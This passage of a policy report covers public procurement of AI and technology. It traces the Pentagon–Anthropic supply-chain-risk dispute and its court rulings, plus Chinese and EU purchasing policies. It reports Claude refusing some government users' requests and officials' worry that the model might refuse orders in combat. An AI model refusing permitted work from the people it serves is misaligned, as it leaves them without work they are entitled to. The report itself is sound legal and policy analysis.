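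States do not seem to make good use of contracts to govern AI. The legal scholar Giulia Cusenza studied the terms on data, intellectual property, testing and security in publicly available state contracts for AI. In an abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), Cusenza concludes that the contracts often fail to address the particular risks of AI. Cusenza attributes this to states' weak bargaining power, their lack of information about the systems and their reliance on generic templates. Unpublished contracts could be better or worse.

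Cusenza proposes joint purchasing and standard AI contracts, which could both give buyers more bargaining power. For *Innovators and Transformers*, Patrucco, Dimand and Smith (2026) interviewed ten state officials, AI sellers and others involved in state purchasing. Their results suggest that a statewide AI policy can change what buyers do, depending on how the state writes it.

California was an early adopter of rules for government purchases of AI. In September 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write guidelines for buying generative AI, and the state published the first version in March 2024. The guidelines tell agencies to assess a system's risks before they buy it and require sellers to disclose generative AI in their bids.

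### Has a contract term changed a model?

There appears to be no well-documented case of a developer retraining a general-purpose model for all its customers because of a term in a US government contract. The public evidence mostly concerns changes to contracts and to the controls around a model. For example, OpenAI rewrote its terms with the Pentagon and sells agencies a version of ChatGPT with extra security controls. Some city employees in Johnson and colleagues' study said they had negotiated safeguards or abandoned a purchase. However, a city's influence over a supplier of specialised software is weak evidence that it could influence a company like OpenAI.

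The nearest case is Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic announced for US national security agencies in June 2025. The company said it built them in response to feedback from government customers and that they refused less often when working with classified material. This shows that a government can get a developer to change how a model behaves. But the change applied to a separate version, it loosened a restriction, and Anthropic did not attribute it to a contract term.

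GSA's clause may produce better evidence, because the seven-day notices will record when a developer weakens the safeguards on a model that agencies use. It will be harder to tell whether a developer decided against such a change to avoid reporting it.

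## How far can a government go in excluding an AI developer from its contracts?

A US agency is largely free to stop buying from an AI developer whose terms it dislikes, as long as it is not punishing the developer for its speech. Under a September 2026 court ruling, the Pentagon can also forbid contractors to use the developer's product in Pentagon work, even if the developer has only insisted on limits in its contract. But no law lets the Pentagon order contractors to end all their business with the developer. These rules come from court decisions in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and an appeal could still change them.

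### From contract talks to a blacklist

Anthropic had worked closely with the military before the two fell out. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic had also relaxed its usual terms to let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

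In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not cover, so a promise to obey the law would offer too little protection. If the two sides could not agree, Anthropic would help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

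Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the country needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later noted that the threatened designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the threat to use the Act treated it as essential to national security.

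The next afternoon President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He formally made the designation under two statutes on 3 March, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

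### Three kinds of exclusion

These orders combined measures with very different reach.

| Measure | Example | Legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | The Pentagon drops Claude and chooses OpenAI | Lawful, unless the reason is unlawful, such as retaliation for speech |
| Barring the product from defence work | A contractor may not build Claude into a Pentagon system | The D.C. Circuit upheld this under one statute; a California court rejected it under the other |
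| Barring all commercial dealings | A defence contractor may not use Claude even for private customers | Unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute allows it |

Trump's order was a government-wide refusal to buy from Anthropic. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity would have done far more damage, because many of the company's private customers and suppliers also work for the military. Amazon and Google, for example, are defence contractors that supply Anthropic with computing power.

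### The two statutes

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the defence act for fiscal 2011 because it worried that global supply chains were exposing military networks to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Agencies had rarely used it before this dispute, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

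| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons | A broader range of information technology |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
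| Purpose or result | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's use | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's use |
| Notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, which can respond before the decision unless the matter is urgent |
| Where to challenge it | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under both statutes, the official must state in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder step could reasonably reduce the risk.

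The differences in wording mattered a great deal in court. Only an enemy would "subvert" a system, but a pilot can innocently "manipulate" the controls of a plane. Challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases, which it filed on 9 March.

### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Neither ruling required the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

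On free speech, Lin had to decide whether the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. The government said it would have, but Lin disagreed, partly because the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a security concern. The punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. In the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

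Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin replied that many defence software suppliers could do the same.

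She ruled that because the Pentagon had shown no urgency, it should have given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to respond before acting. She also found that the designation violated Section 3252, which she read as dealing with covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would work but had not explained which ones he considered. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael held a different post.

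Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin still found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they cut off Claude, because they were carrying out a retaliatory order.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

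On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, to arrange or control something skilfully, and read "deny" as refusing to grant or allow. On that reading, a supplier that controls its product in a way that stops the government from using it can be a supply chain risk, whatever its motives.

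Katsas found plenty of evidence that Anthropic controls Claude in this way. The company trains the model to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account of the ruling, says press reports linked this episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

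Lin had considered much of the same evidence and given it less weight. The refusals she examined occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. Katsas's stronger point was that even if Anthropic cannot reach an installed model, it shapes each new version through training, and the military cannot rely forever on models "trapped in amber". The Pentagon can test a new version, but a test may not reveal every refusal that could matter in combat.

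Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. He also ruled that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic later saw the evidence, responded and lost. He thought the Pentagon's need to act quickly justified hearing from the company afterwards. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) says it received the full determination on 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth signed it. On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider.

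On free speech, he agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety, but found that the company was excluded for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for that campaigning. The two courts reached different conclusions partly because they judged different measures. Lin ruled on the social media posts and the ban on all commercial dealings, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed the narrower exclusion under the 2018 Act. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the older statute, so both rulings can stand.

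### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had used "manipulate" in a narrower sense. The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding an unwanted function. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific ones before it. Henderson concluded that the Act covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and found support in the records of Congress's deliberations.

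Anthropic had not deceived anyone about its two limits, and Henderson did not think Congress meant to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. In her view, the majority's reasoning meant that a contractor willing and able to enforce an openly agreed limit posed more than a risk, because it would be certain to "manipulate" its product as soon as the Pentagon considered the limit unreasonable.

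CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, sets out both readings of the statute. The majority can point out that Congress chose "any person" in 2018, when it already had a law about an "adversary". But "any person" also fits Henderson's view, since a criminal or a disloyal employee can sabotage a product without working for a foreign enemy. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements described different threats.

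### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Supreme Court decisions, the circuit's own precedents and Lin's judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In a separate August ruling, which Lin cited, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon should have given the Chinese sensor maker Hesai notice before calling it a Chinese military company, because the Pentagon had shown no particular need for urgency.

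The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and the full court rarely rehears cases, but the split vote and the importance of the question improve Anthropic's chances.

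In California, the government appealed the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After the August judgment, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal again. It is unclear whether it has done so.

### Buyer or regulator?

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government can generally choose its suppliers as a private buyer would. The government has less freedom when it uses its purchases to control what companies do outside their government contracts.

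In the 1980s Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the policy because the state was using it to punish them, and Congress had given that task to a federal board. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), a Massachusetts agency required contractors on a harbour clean-up to accept a labour agreement that banned strikes. The Court allowed this because the agency was trying to get its own project finished, as a private owner might.

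Both cases concerned state rules that might conflict with federal law, but in 1996 the D.C. Circuit applied *Gould* to the federal government too, striking down an order by President Clinton that denied federal contracts to companies that permanently replaced striking workers. A rule about which AI can run in a Pentagon system looks like the *Boston Harbor* agreement, while a ban on all dealings with Anthropic looks more like Wisconsin's punishment. The comparison is imperfect because federal labour law governs strikes, but no federal statute governs the limits an AI developer may set.

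US states face a further limit if they exclude suppliers for reasons of foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bids for state contracts from companies doing business with Burma, because it interfered with sanctions Congress had approved.

In her First Amendment analysis, Lin also distinguished between the government as a buyer and as a regulator. When the government ends a contract because of what a contractor said, courts usually weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's needs as a customer. The Supreme Court extended this test to contractors in 1996, in a case about a Kansas rubbish collector who had criticised county officials. Lin thought the test did not apply to Anthropic because a permanent government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors went far beyond ending a contract.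 She added that Anthropic would have won even under that test.

### When a funding condition restricts speech

The Constitution also limits what the government can demand in return for money. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred federally funded family-planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. Clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programmes paid for with other money, so the rule defined what the government was funding.

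The Court took the opposite view in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had funded groups to fight HIV and AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A group cannot hold that policy only while it is spending federal money, so the condition controlled its speech outside the programme as well.

A requirement that the military's version of Claude be available for every lawful use looks closer to *Rust*, because it describes the product the Pentagon wants to buy. A requirement that Anthropic lift the same limits for private customers, or publicly endorse the Pentagon's views on autonomous weapons, would be closer to the 2013 case. Neither court decided the Anthropic dispute on this basis. Courts also have not settled how far an AI model's answers count as its developer's speech, which could matter if a company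 challenges the GSA clause's tests for "ideological content".

### What has the exclusion changed?

Nobody has published a reliable measure of what the dispute cost Anthropic. Its finance chief predicted a loss of "multiple billions", and the company estimated that the full set of orders would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent. Lin blocked the orders after they had been in force for only 27 days, too soon to test that estimate. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract did switch to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

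Anthropic kept growing quickly while the exclusion under the 2018 Act remained in force, which suggests that a developer with many private customers can survive losing the Pentagon's business. But as Lin noted when the government cited this growth, it is weak evidence of what a ban on all dealings with defence contractors would do.

Some contractors seem to be more cautious than the law requires. Trade associations told the California court that their members had ended contracts and frozen partnerships. The Justice Department had told the same court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The department also said the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a Pentagon system. But those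 assurances did not cover the 2018 Act. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude throughout its business may find dropping them simpler than proving it kept the model out of its defence work.

The effect on other developers' terms is even harder to judge, because most of their military contracts are private. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised its concerns, so those suppliers may have been willing to accept his terms without any threat. OpenAI later added wording on surveillance after public criticism, so the government was not the only source of pressure on its terms. Some OpenAI and Google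 employees supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity.

### Who should set the limits on military AI?

The government's main argument rests on democratic control. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that a supplier that can withhold or restrict an important technology creates a risk in combat even if it intends no sabotage. In April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any Anthropic model built into its sensitive systems, according to a Fox News story carried by WFMD.

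This is a strong argument for choosing another supplier. A commander should not have to wonder whether a model will refuse an order, and Michael said that Anthropic had suggested officials call the company to request exceptions to its limits. The argument also gives some support for keeping Claude out of contractors' military systems, where the Pentagon might otherwise depend on it without knowing, but almost none for banning a contractor's private use of Claude. It is also hard to reconcile with the government's own conduct, since officials were discussing new work with Anthropic by April and, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency had begun to use the company's Mythos model.

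Critics mostly accept that the Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude, but they object to treating a contract dispute as a security threat. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA adds that the ruling will make technology companies less certain about working with the military. The association had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, and its members sell to the government, but the wording of the decision supports its concern. Many ordinary software licences let the seller limit how customers use a product or cut off customers who do not pay. Under the majority's definition, an agency could describe such a term as a supply chain risk.

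The agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure would suffice. These requirements protect suppliers less if courts defer heavily to officials on national security and accept a "clean break" as a reason not to consider narrower measures. The head of any executive agency, not only the Pentagon, can use the 2018 Act, under this administration or a later one. If the ruling stands, Congress could narrow the Act to cover only malicious or deceptive conduct. Agencies could then still reject a supplier's terms, but only through ordinary purchasing decisions.

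## How do China and Europe use public purchasing?

China uses public purchasing mainly to build its own technology industry. Its agencies give domestic products a price advantage, and many state buyers now avoid foreign chips and software altogether. This has moved sales to Chinese suppliers, but there is little good evidence that it has made them more innovative. The European Union does less to favour its own companies through purchasing. It has urged member states to keep risky suppliers out of 5G networks, and in 2025 it shut Chinese companies out of large public tenders for medical devices because China restricts European ones.

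These measures have different aims, which affects what a foreign company can do to regain access.

| Aim | Example | How a foreign company can get back in |
|---|---|---|
| Favour domestic production | China's 20 per cent price advantage | Make the product in China |
| Exclude risky suppliers | European limits on Huawei in 5G networks | Often it cannot, because the worry is its home government |
| Win reciprocal access | EU limits on Chinese medical devices | Wait for its own government to open its market |

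### China's price advantage

China's procurement law requires agencies to buy domestic goods, with exceptions such as products they cannot get in China, according to JETRO's *中国政府調達における一部物品の国産品基準の概要および今後の見通しについて* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency. But for years the government did not clearly define "domestic product". A cabinet notice, the General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于在政府采购中实施本国产品标准及相关政策的通知* (2025), set out a definition that took effect on 1 January 2026.

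When domestic and other products compete for a contract, a Chinese agency takes 20 per cent off the domestic bid before comparing prices. A domestic product can therefore cost up to 25 per cent more and still win, as Zhou points out in *New Procurement Rules Favor “Made in China”*. For example, if an importer offers a laboratory instrument for 1 million yuan and a domestic supplier offers one for 1.24 million, the agency treats the domestic bid as 992,000 yuan. The domestic supplier wins on price, and the agency pays it the full 1.24 million.

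To qualify, a product has to become something new in China, with a new name and use. Assembly can count, but packaging, labelling and simple painting do not. Parts made in China must also make up a set share of the product's cost, and for some products particular parts or manufacturing steps must be Chinese. The finance ministry has five years to set these extra requirements, product by product. Until it sets them for a given product, production in China is enough.

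China's industry and finance ministries published the first five draft standards for domestic products in government procurement on 30 October 2026. *我国拟出台首批政府采购本国产品标准* (周 and 申, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists the products covered as industrial robots, electron microscopes, gas analysers, water treatment equipment and small and medium-sized helicopters. Chinese-made components would have to make up at least 70 per cent of a robot's cost, and companies would have to do work such as precision-machining its gears in China. The robot standard would take effect three years after the ministries issue it.

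The notice bases the price advantage on where a product is made, regardless of who owns the manufacturer. A German company can get the advantage for a machine made at its factory in Suzhou, but a Chinese company cannot get it for the same machine imported from its factory in Vietnam. Agencies may not discriminate by brand or by the investor's country. The Shanghai Municipal Finance Bureau's *关于贯彻落实政府采购本国产品标准及政策有关事项的通知* (2026) applies the price advantage even in tenders closed to imports, so a Chinese-made product that fails the standard is at a disadvantage against one that meets it.

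Suppliers certify their own products, much as American contractors do under Section 889. An agency must accept a proper declaration without asking for more proof, but it must publish the winner's declaration, which lets losing bidders challenge it.

Critics in China worry that the standards will protect backward companies. In a second Xinhua article, *政府采购中的本国产品如何认定，首批标准拟出台* (周 and 申, 2026), the economist Zhao Yong replies that the rules on key parts push companies towards harder and more valuable work. That may be true of a robot maker that now imports its gears. But a company that already meets the standard can charge up to a quarter more than an importer without improving anything.

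### Earlier lists of "indigenous innovation" products

China tried a more openly nationalist policy in the 2000s. Baden's *Domestic Innovation and Government Procurement Policies* describes a 2006 science plan that directed agencies to favour "indigenous innovation" products. Rules from 2007 gave these products a price preference of 5 to 10 per cent in tenders decided on price alone. To qualify, a company generally needed Chinese rights to the intellectual property and a Chinese-owned trademark. Provinces and cities drew up lists of approved products. Shanghai's 2009 list had 523 products, only two of them from companies with foreign investors, and Chinese partners held the majority in both companies. Wuhan's list mostly contained products from the city and its province, so it also put companies from the rest of China at a disadvantage.

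Foreign companies and governments objected, and in January 2011 President Hu Jintao promised to separate innovation policy from government purchasing. The finance ministry cancelled three central rules that summer, and in November the cabinet told local governments to stop applying theirs. The US-China Business Council's *Status Report* (2014) found that 19 provinces had published measures to comply and 12 had not. It also found seven local rules, issued after the cabinet's order, that linked innovation to purchasing. In the council's 2012 survey, 85 per cent of member companies had seen no improvement in their chances of selling to Chinese government bodies. The council lobbies for American companies, and it ran the survey only about a year after the order, but the local rules it found are on the public record.

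### Did the preferences raise innovation?

In the most direct test of the lists, a 2015 dissertation at RAND's graduate school, Eric Warner found no economically significant effect on patenting, either nationally or for individual companies. Warner compared how patenting changed where the policy applied with how it changed elsewhere, which removes trends common to both groups, such as China's patent boom.

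The result is a reason not to assume that a purchasing preference leads to invention, but it is not conclusive. China withdrew the central rules after about four years, which may be too short for new research to lead to patent applications. Patents are also a poor measure of innovation in China, where quotas and subsidies encouraged companies to file weak ones.

More recent work is more favourable. *Public Procurement of Innovation and Regional Technological Diversification*, by Ma, Dong and colleagues, uses 2.24 million Chinese procurement contracts and 2.41 million patents from 2016 to 2021. It reports that government purchases of innovative products can help a region move into technologies unlike those it already has. This outcome differs from the one Warner measured, because a region can enter a new field without becoming good at it. The study also concerns purchases of innovation, which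 an agency can make without favouring Chinese companies.

### Replacing foreign software and computers

China's campaign to replace foreign technology in the state sector, known as Xinchuang, goes much further than a price advantage. In September 2022 the agency that oversees state-owned companies issued Document 79, which told companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter, according to *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology* (Lin, 2024) in the Wall Street Journal. Officials reportedly showed the order to executives but did not let them copy it. CSET, which translated the public version, notes that it does not mention removing foreign software. The evidence for the instruction to replace foreign software is therefore the newspaper's unnamed sources and the change in what state buyers ask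 for.

Some Chinese public buyers have switched from foreign to Chinese processors. In 2018 the customs office in Ningbo wanted servers with Intel processors and preferred brands such as Dell. In 2023 it asked for Chinese servers with Huawei chips. All ten lots in a 2026 joint laptop tender for the Communist Party's central offices and the national legislature's staff were for machines with Chinese processors, according to the technology site Kuai Keji's *近年来首次！中直机关笔记本采购清一色国产芯片* (2026). A year earlier, four of the 16 lots had been for Intel or AMD machines.

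Intel and AMD lost on laptops because the buyers asked only for machines built on five named families of Chinese chips. The price advantage does not explain the result. No component rule for laptops is in force, so an Intel laptop assembled in China would probably still count as domestic.

Foreign suppliers have lost a lot of business in China. Hewlett Packard Enterprise got an estimated 14.1 per cent of its revenue there in 2018 and 4 per cent in 2023. Chinese companies took more than half of the country's database software market for the first time in 2022. State purchasing probably contributed to both, but American sanctions gave Chinese companies their own reasons to avoid American suppliers, and the move to cloud computing helped Alibaba and Huawei.

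Some of the Chinese products have also improved. A local official told Lin that in 2016 it took a whole day to open and close a spreadsheet on KylinOS, a Chinese operating system. By 2024 the official thought it was about as usable as Windows 7, which came out in 2009. This is the argument for protecting a young industry, because software improves when many people use it and complain. In the meantime, users have to put up with worse software. Some state companies were delaying replacing essential business systems because they doubted that the Chinese versions were stable enough.

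### AI chips in state-funded data centres

China has reportedly applied a similar rule to AI chips as a condition of state funding. In November 2025, two unnamed sources told Reuters that new data centres receiving any state money must use only domestic AI chips. Regulators ordered projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would decide case by case on projects further along. The sources did not know whether the order covered the whole country (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, carried by Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

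The condition could affect much of the industry, because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding. One private developer in the north-west that had planned to use Nvidia chips put its project on hold. A draft five-year plan would go further by building a national network of data centres for about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion), with Chinese suppliers providing at least 80 per cent of the core technology. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) attributes these details to a Bloomberg report. State telecoms companies, already large customers for Chinese hardware, would run most of the network. *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* (Liu, 2026) reports that Huawei's partners were the main winners when China Telecom spent $1.7 billion on 40,000 servers.

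These orders give Chinese chipmakers the assured demand that American missile programmes once gave makers of integrated circuits. Unlike in the American case, however, Chinese AI developers can already see better chips on sale elsewhere, and US export controls limit how many advanced chips companies such as Huawei can get made. A data centre limited to scarce or weaker chips may train fewer or worse models. Beijing seems to recognise this problem, since in July 2026 it reportedly planned to let leading AI companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026).

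### Retaliation against American companies

On 22 June 2026, China's finance ministry barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies. The commerce ministry separately stopped exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to ten American companies. Two weeks earlier, the Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies to its 1260H list. The commerce ministry called the measures a response to that list and described all the American companies as "military-related" (MOFCOM (2026)).

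China's purchasing ban will cost the targeted companies very little. They include Lockheed Martin, Boeing's defence business and the drone maker Shield AI. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* explains that most of them had no sales to Chinese agencies to lose, because the United States has had an arms embargo on China since 1989. The ban also exempts products from American-owned companies in China. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) interprets the choice of targets as a sign that China wanted to avoid a serious escalation.

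It was still the first time China had used this tool against American companies, and Geopolitechs describes it as a warning to others. An American maker of hospital scanners or office computers has far more Chinese government business to lose than Lockheed Martin.

### What the WTO agreement requires

The Government Procurement Agreement, a treaty within the World Trade Organization (WTO), limits how far its members can favour their own companies. Each member lists the agencies and types of purchase it opens to the others, usually above a minimum value. For those purchases, an agency must treat suppliers and goods from other members no less favourably than domestic ones, and it may not require local content as a condition of a contract. These rules do not cover agencies or purchases that a member leaves off its list.

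WTO members can choose whether to join its Agreement on Government Procurement. In 2024 the agreement had 22 parties, including the United States, the EU, the UK, Japan, Canada and South Korea. China promised to work towards joining when it entered the WTO in 2001 and applied in 2007, but the existing parties have not accepted its offers. China can therefore give its own products a 20 per cent advantage, and other countries can shut out Chinese suppliers, without breaking the agreement. China's 2025 notice says that treaties override it, so if China joined on normal terms, it would have to give up the advantage for purchases the agreement covers.

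The agreement's security exception lets a member take any action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests when it buys arms or makes purchases "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". This wording leaves a lot to the government's judgement, but no WTO panel has ruled on how much. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel decided that it could review some uses of a similar exception in the WTO's main agreement on goods. A member that used the procurement exception to protect an ordinary office supplier might therefore have to justify doing so.

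The exception matters most when members exclude each other's companies. An EU rule that excluded American cloud providers from public contracts could break the agreement unless the purchase fell outside the EU's list or the exception applied. A rule that excluded Huawei would be much less likely to break it.

### Europe's uneven limits on 5G suppliers

In January 2020 the EU's member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, agreed on a "toolbox" of 5G security measures. It recommends that governments assess each supplier's risk and keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of mobile networks. Unlike Section 889, these limits mainly affect what private phone companies buy. They are only recommendations because national security is largely a matter for each member state.

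By June 2023, 24 of the 27 EU members had adopted or were preparing laws that let them restrict telecom suppliers, but only ten had imposed restrictions. The Commission named Huawei and ZTE as riskier than other suppliers and said it would keep its own communications off networks that used their equipment. Germany waited until July 2024 to agree with its phone companies that they would remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their core networks by the end of 2026. Spain kept buying from Huawei, including storage for court-ordered wiretaps.

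Cost helps explain the difference. A country whose operators had built their networks with Huawei equipment faced a large bill for replacing it, and the EU offered no money with its toolbox, whereas the United States had a fund for rural carriers. Governments also disagreed about how dangerous the equipment was and how China might retaliate.

### Medical devices and reciprocal access

The EU's International Procurement Instrument, a 2022 law, lets the Commission restrict bidders from a country that shuts European companies out of its own public contracts. The Commission's first investigation under the law covered medical devices in China. In January 2025 it reported that 87 per cent of the Chinese public contracts it examined excluded or discriminated against imported devices.

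In June 2025 the EU barred Chinese companies from public contracts worth more than €5 million for medical devices. Winning bidders from elsewhere may also source no more than half of a contract's value from China. The law aims to put pressure on Beijing without disrupting every hospital, so hospitals can still buy Chinese devices through smaller contracts. That exception would make no sense if the Commission thought the devices were dangerous.

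China responded in July 2025 by barring EU companies from its government purchases of medical devices above 45 million yuan, about $6 million. It exempted European companies that manufacture in China. The EU measure has led to retaliation but not, as far as is publicly known, to a more open Chinese market. It may even make China's price advantage more attractive, since European companies now have another reason to build their devices there.

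### Model contract clauses for AI

The EU also publishes model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. A network of public buyers supported by the Commission issued the first set in 2023, drawing on terms developed by the city of Amsterdam, and revised the clauses in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. There is a full version for systems the Act treats as high-risk, such as some tools for deciding who gets public benefits, and a lighter version for other AI. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, allow human oversight and accept audits.

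The European clauses are voluntary, and a buyer has to attach them to a contract that covers matters such as price and liability. GSA's clause is mandatory in the contracts it covers, so a seller has less room to negotiate it away. The European clauses give a small town well-drafted terms to propose, but the town has little leverage if a large developer refuses to sign. There appears to be no public count of how many contracts include the European clauses.

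### European proposals and the UK's exclusion list

The Commission has proposed or promised several laws that would make more use of purchasing, or put binding duties on suppliers.

| Measure | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Medicines Act | Make public buyers consider security of supply as well as price, and in some cases favour medicines made in the EU | Proposed March 2025; Parliament and national governments had negotiating positions by January 2026 |
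| Cloud and AI Development Act | Set a common approach to public purchases of cloud services | Announced April 2025, with a proposal planned for 2026 |
| Biotech Act | Speed up approvals and require sellers of sensitive biotechnology products, such as some synthetic DNA, to check customers | Proposed December 2025 |
| Revised Cybersecurity Act | Let the EU require phone companies to remove high-risk suppliers' key equipment | Proposed January 2026 |

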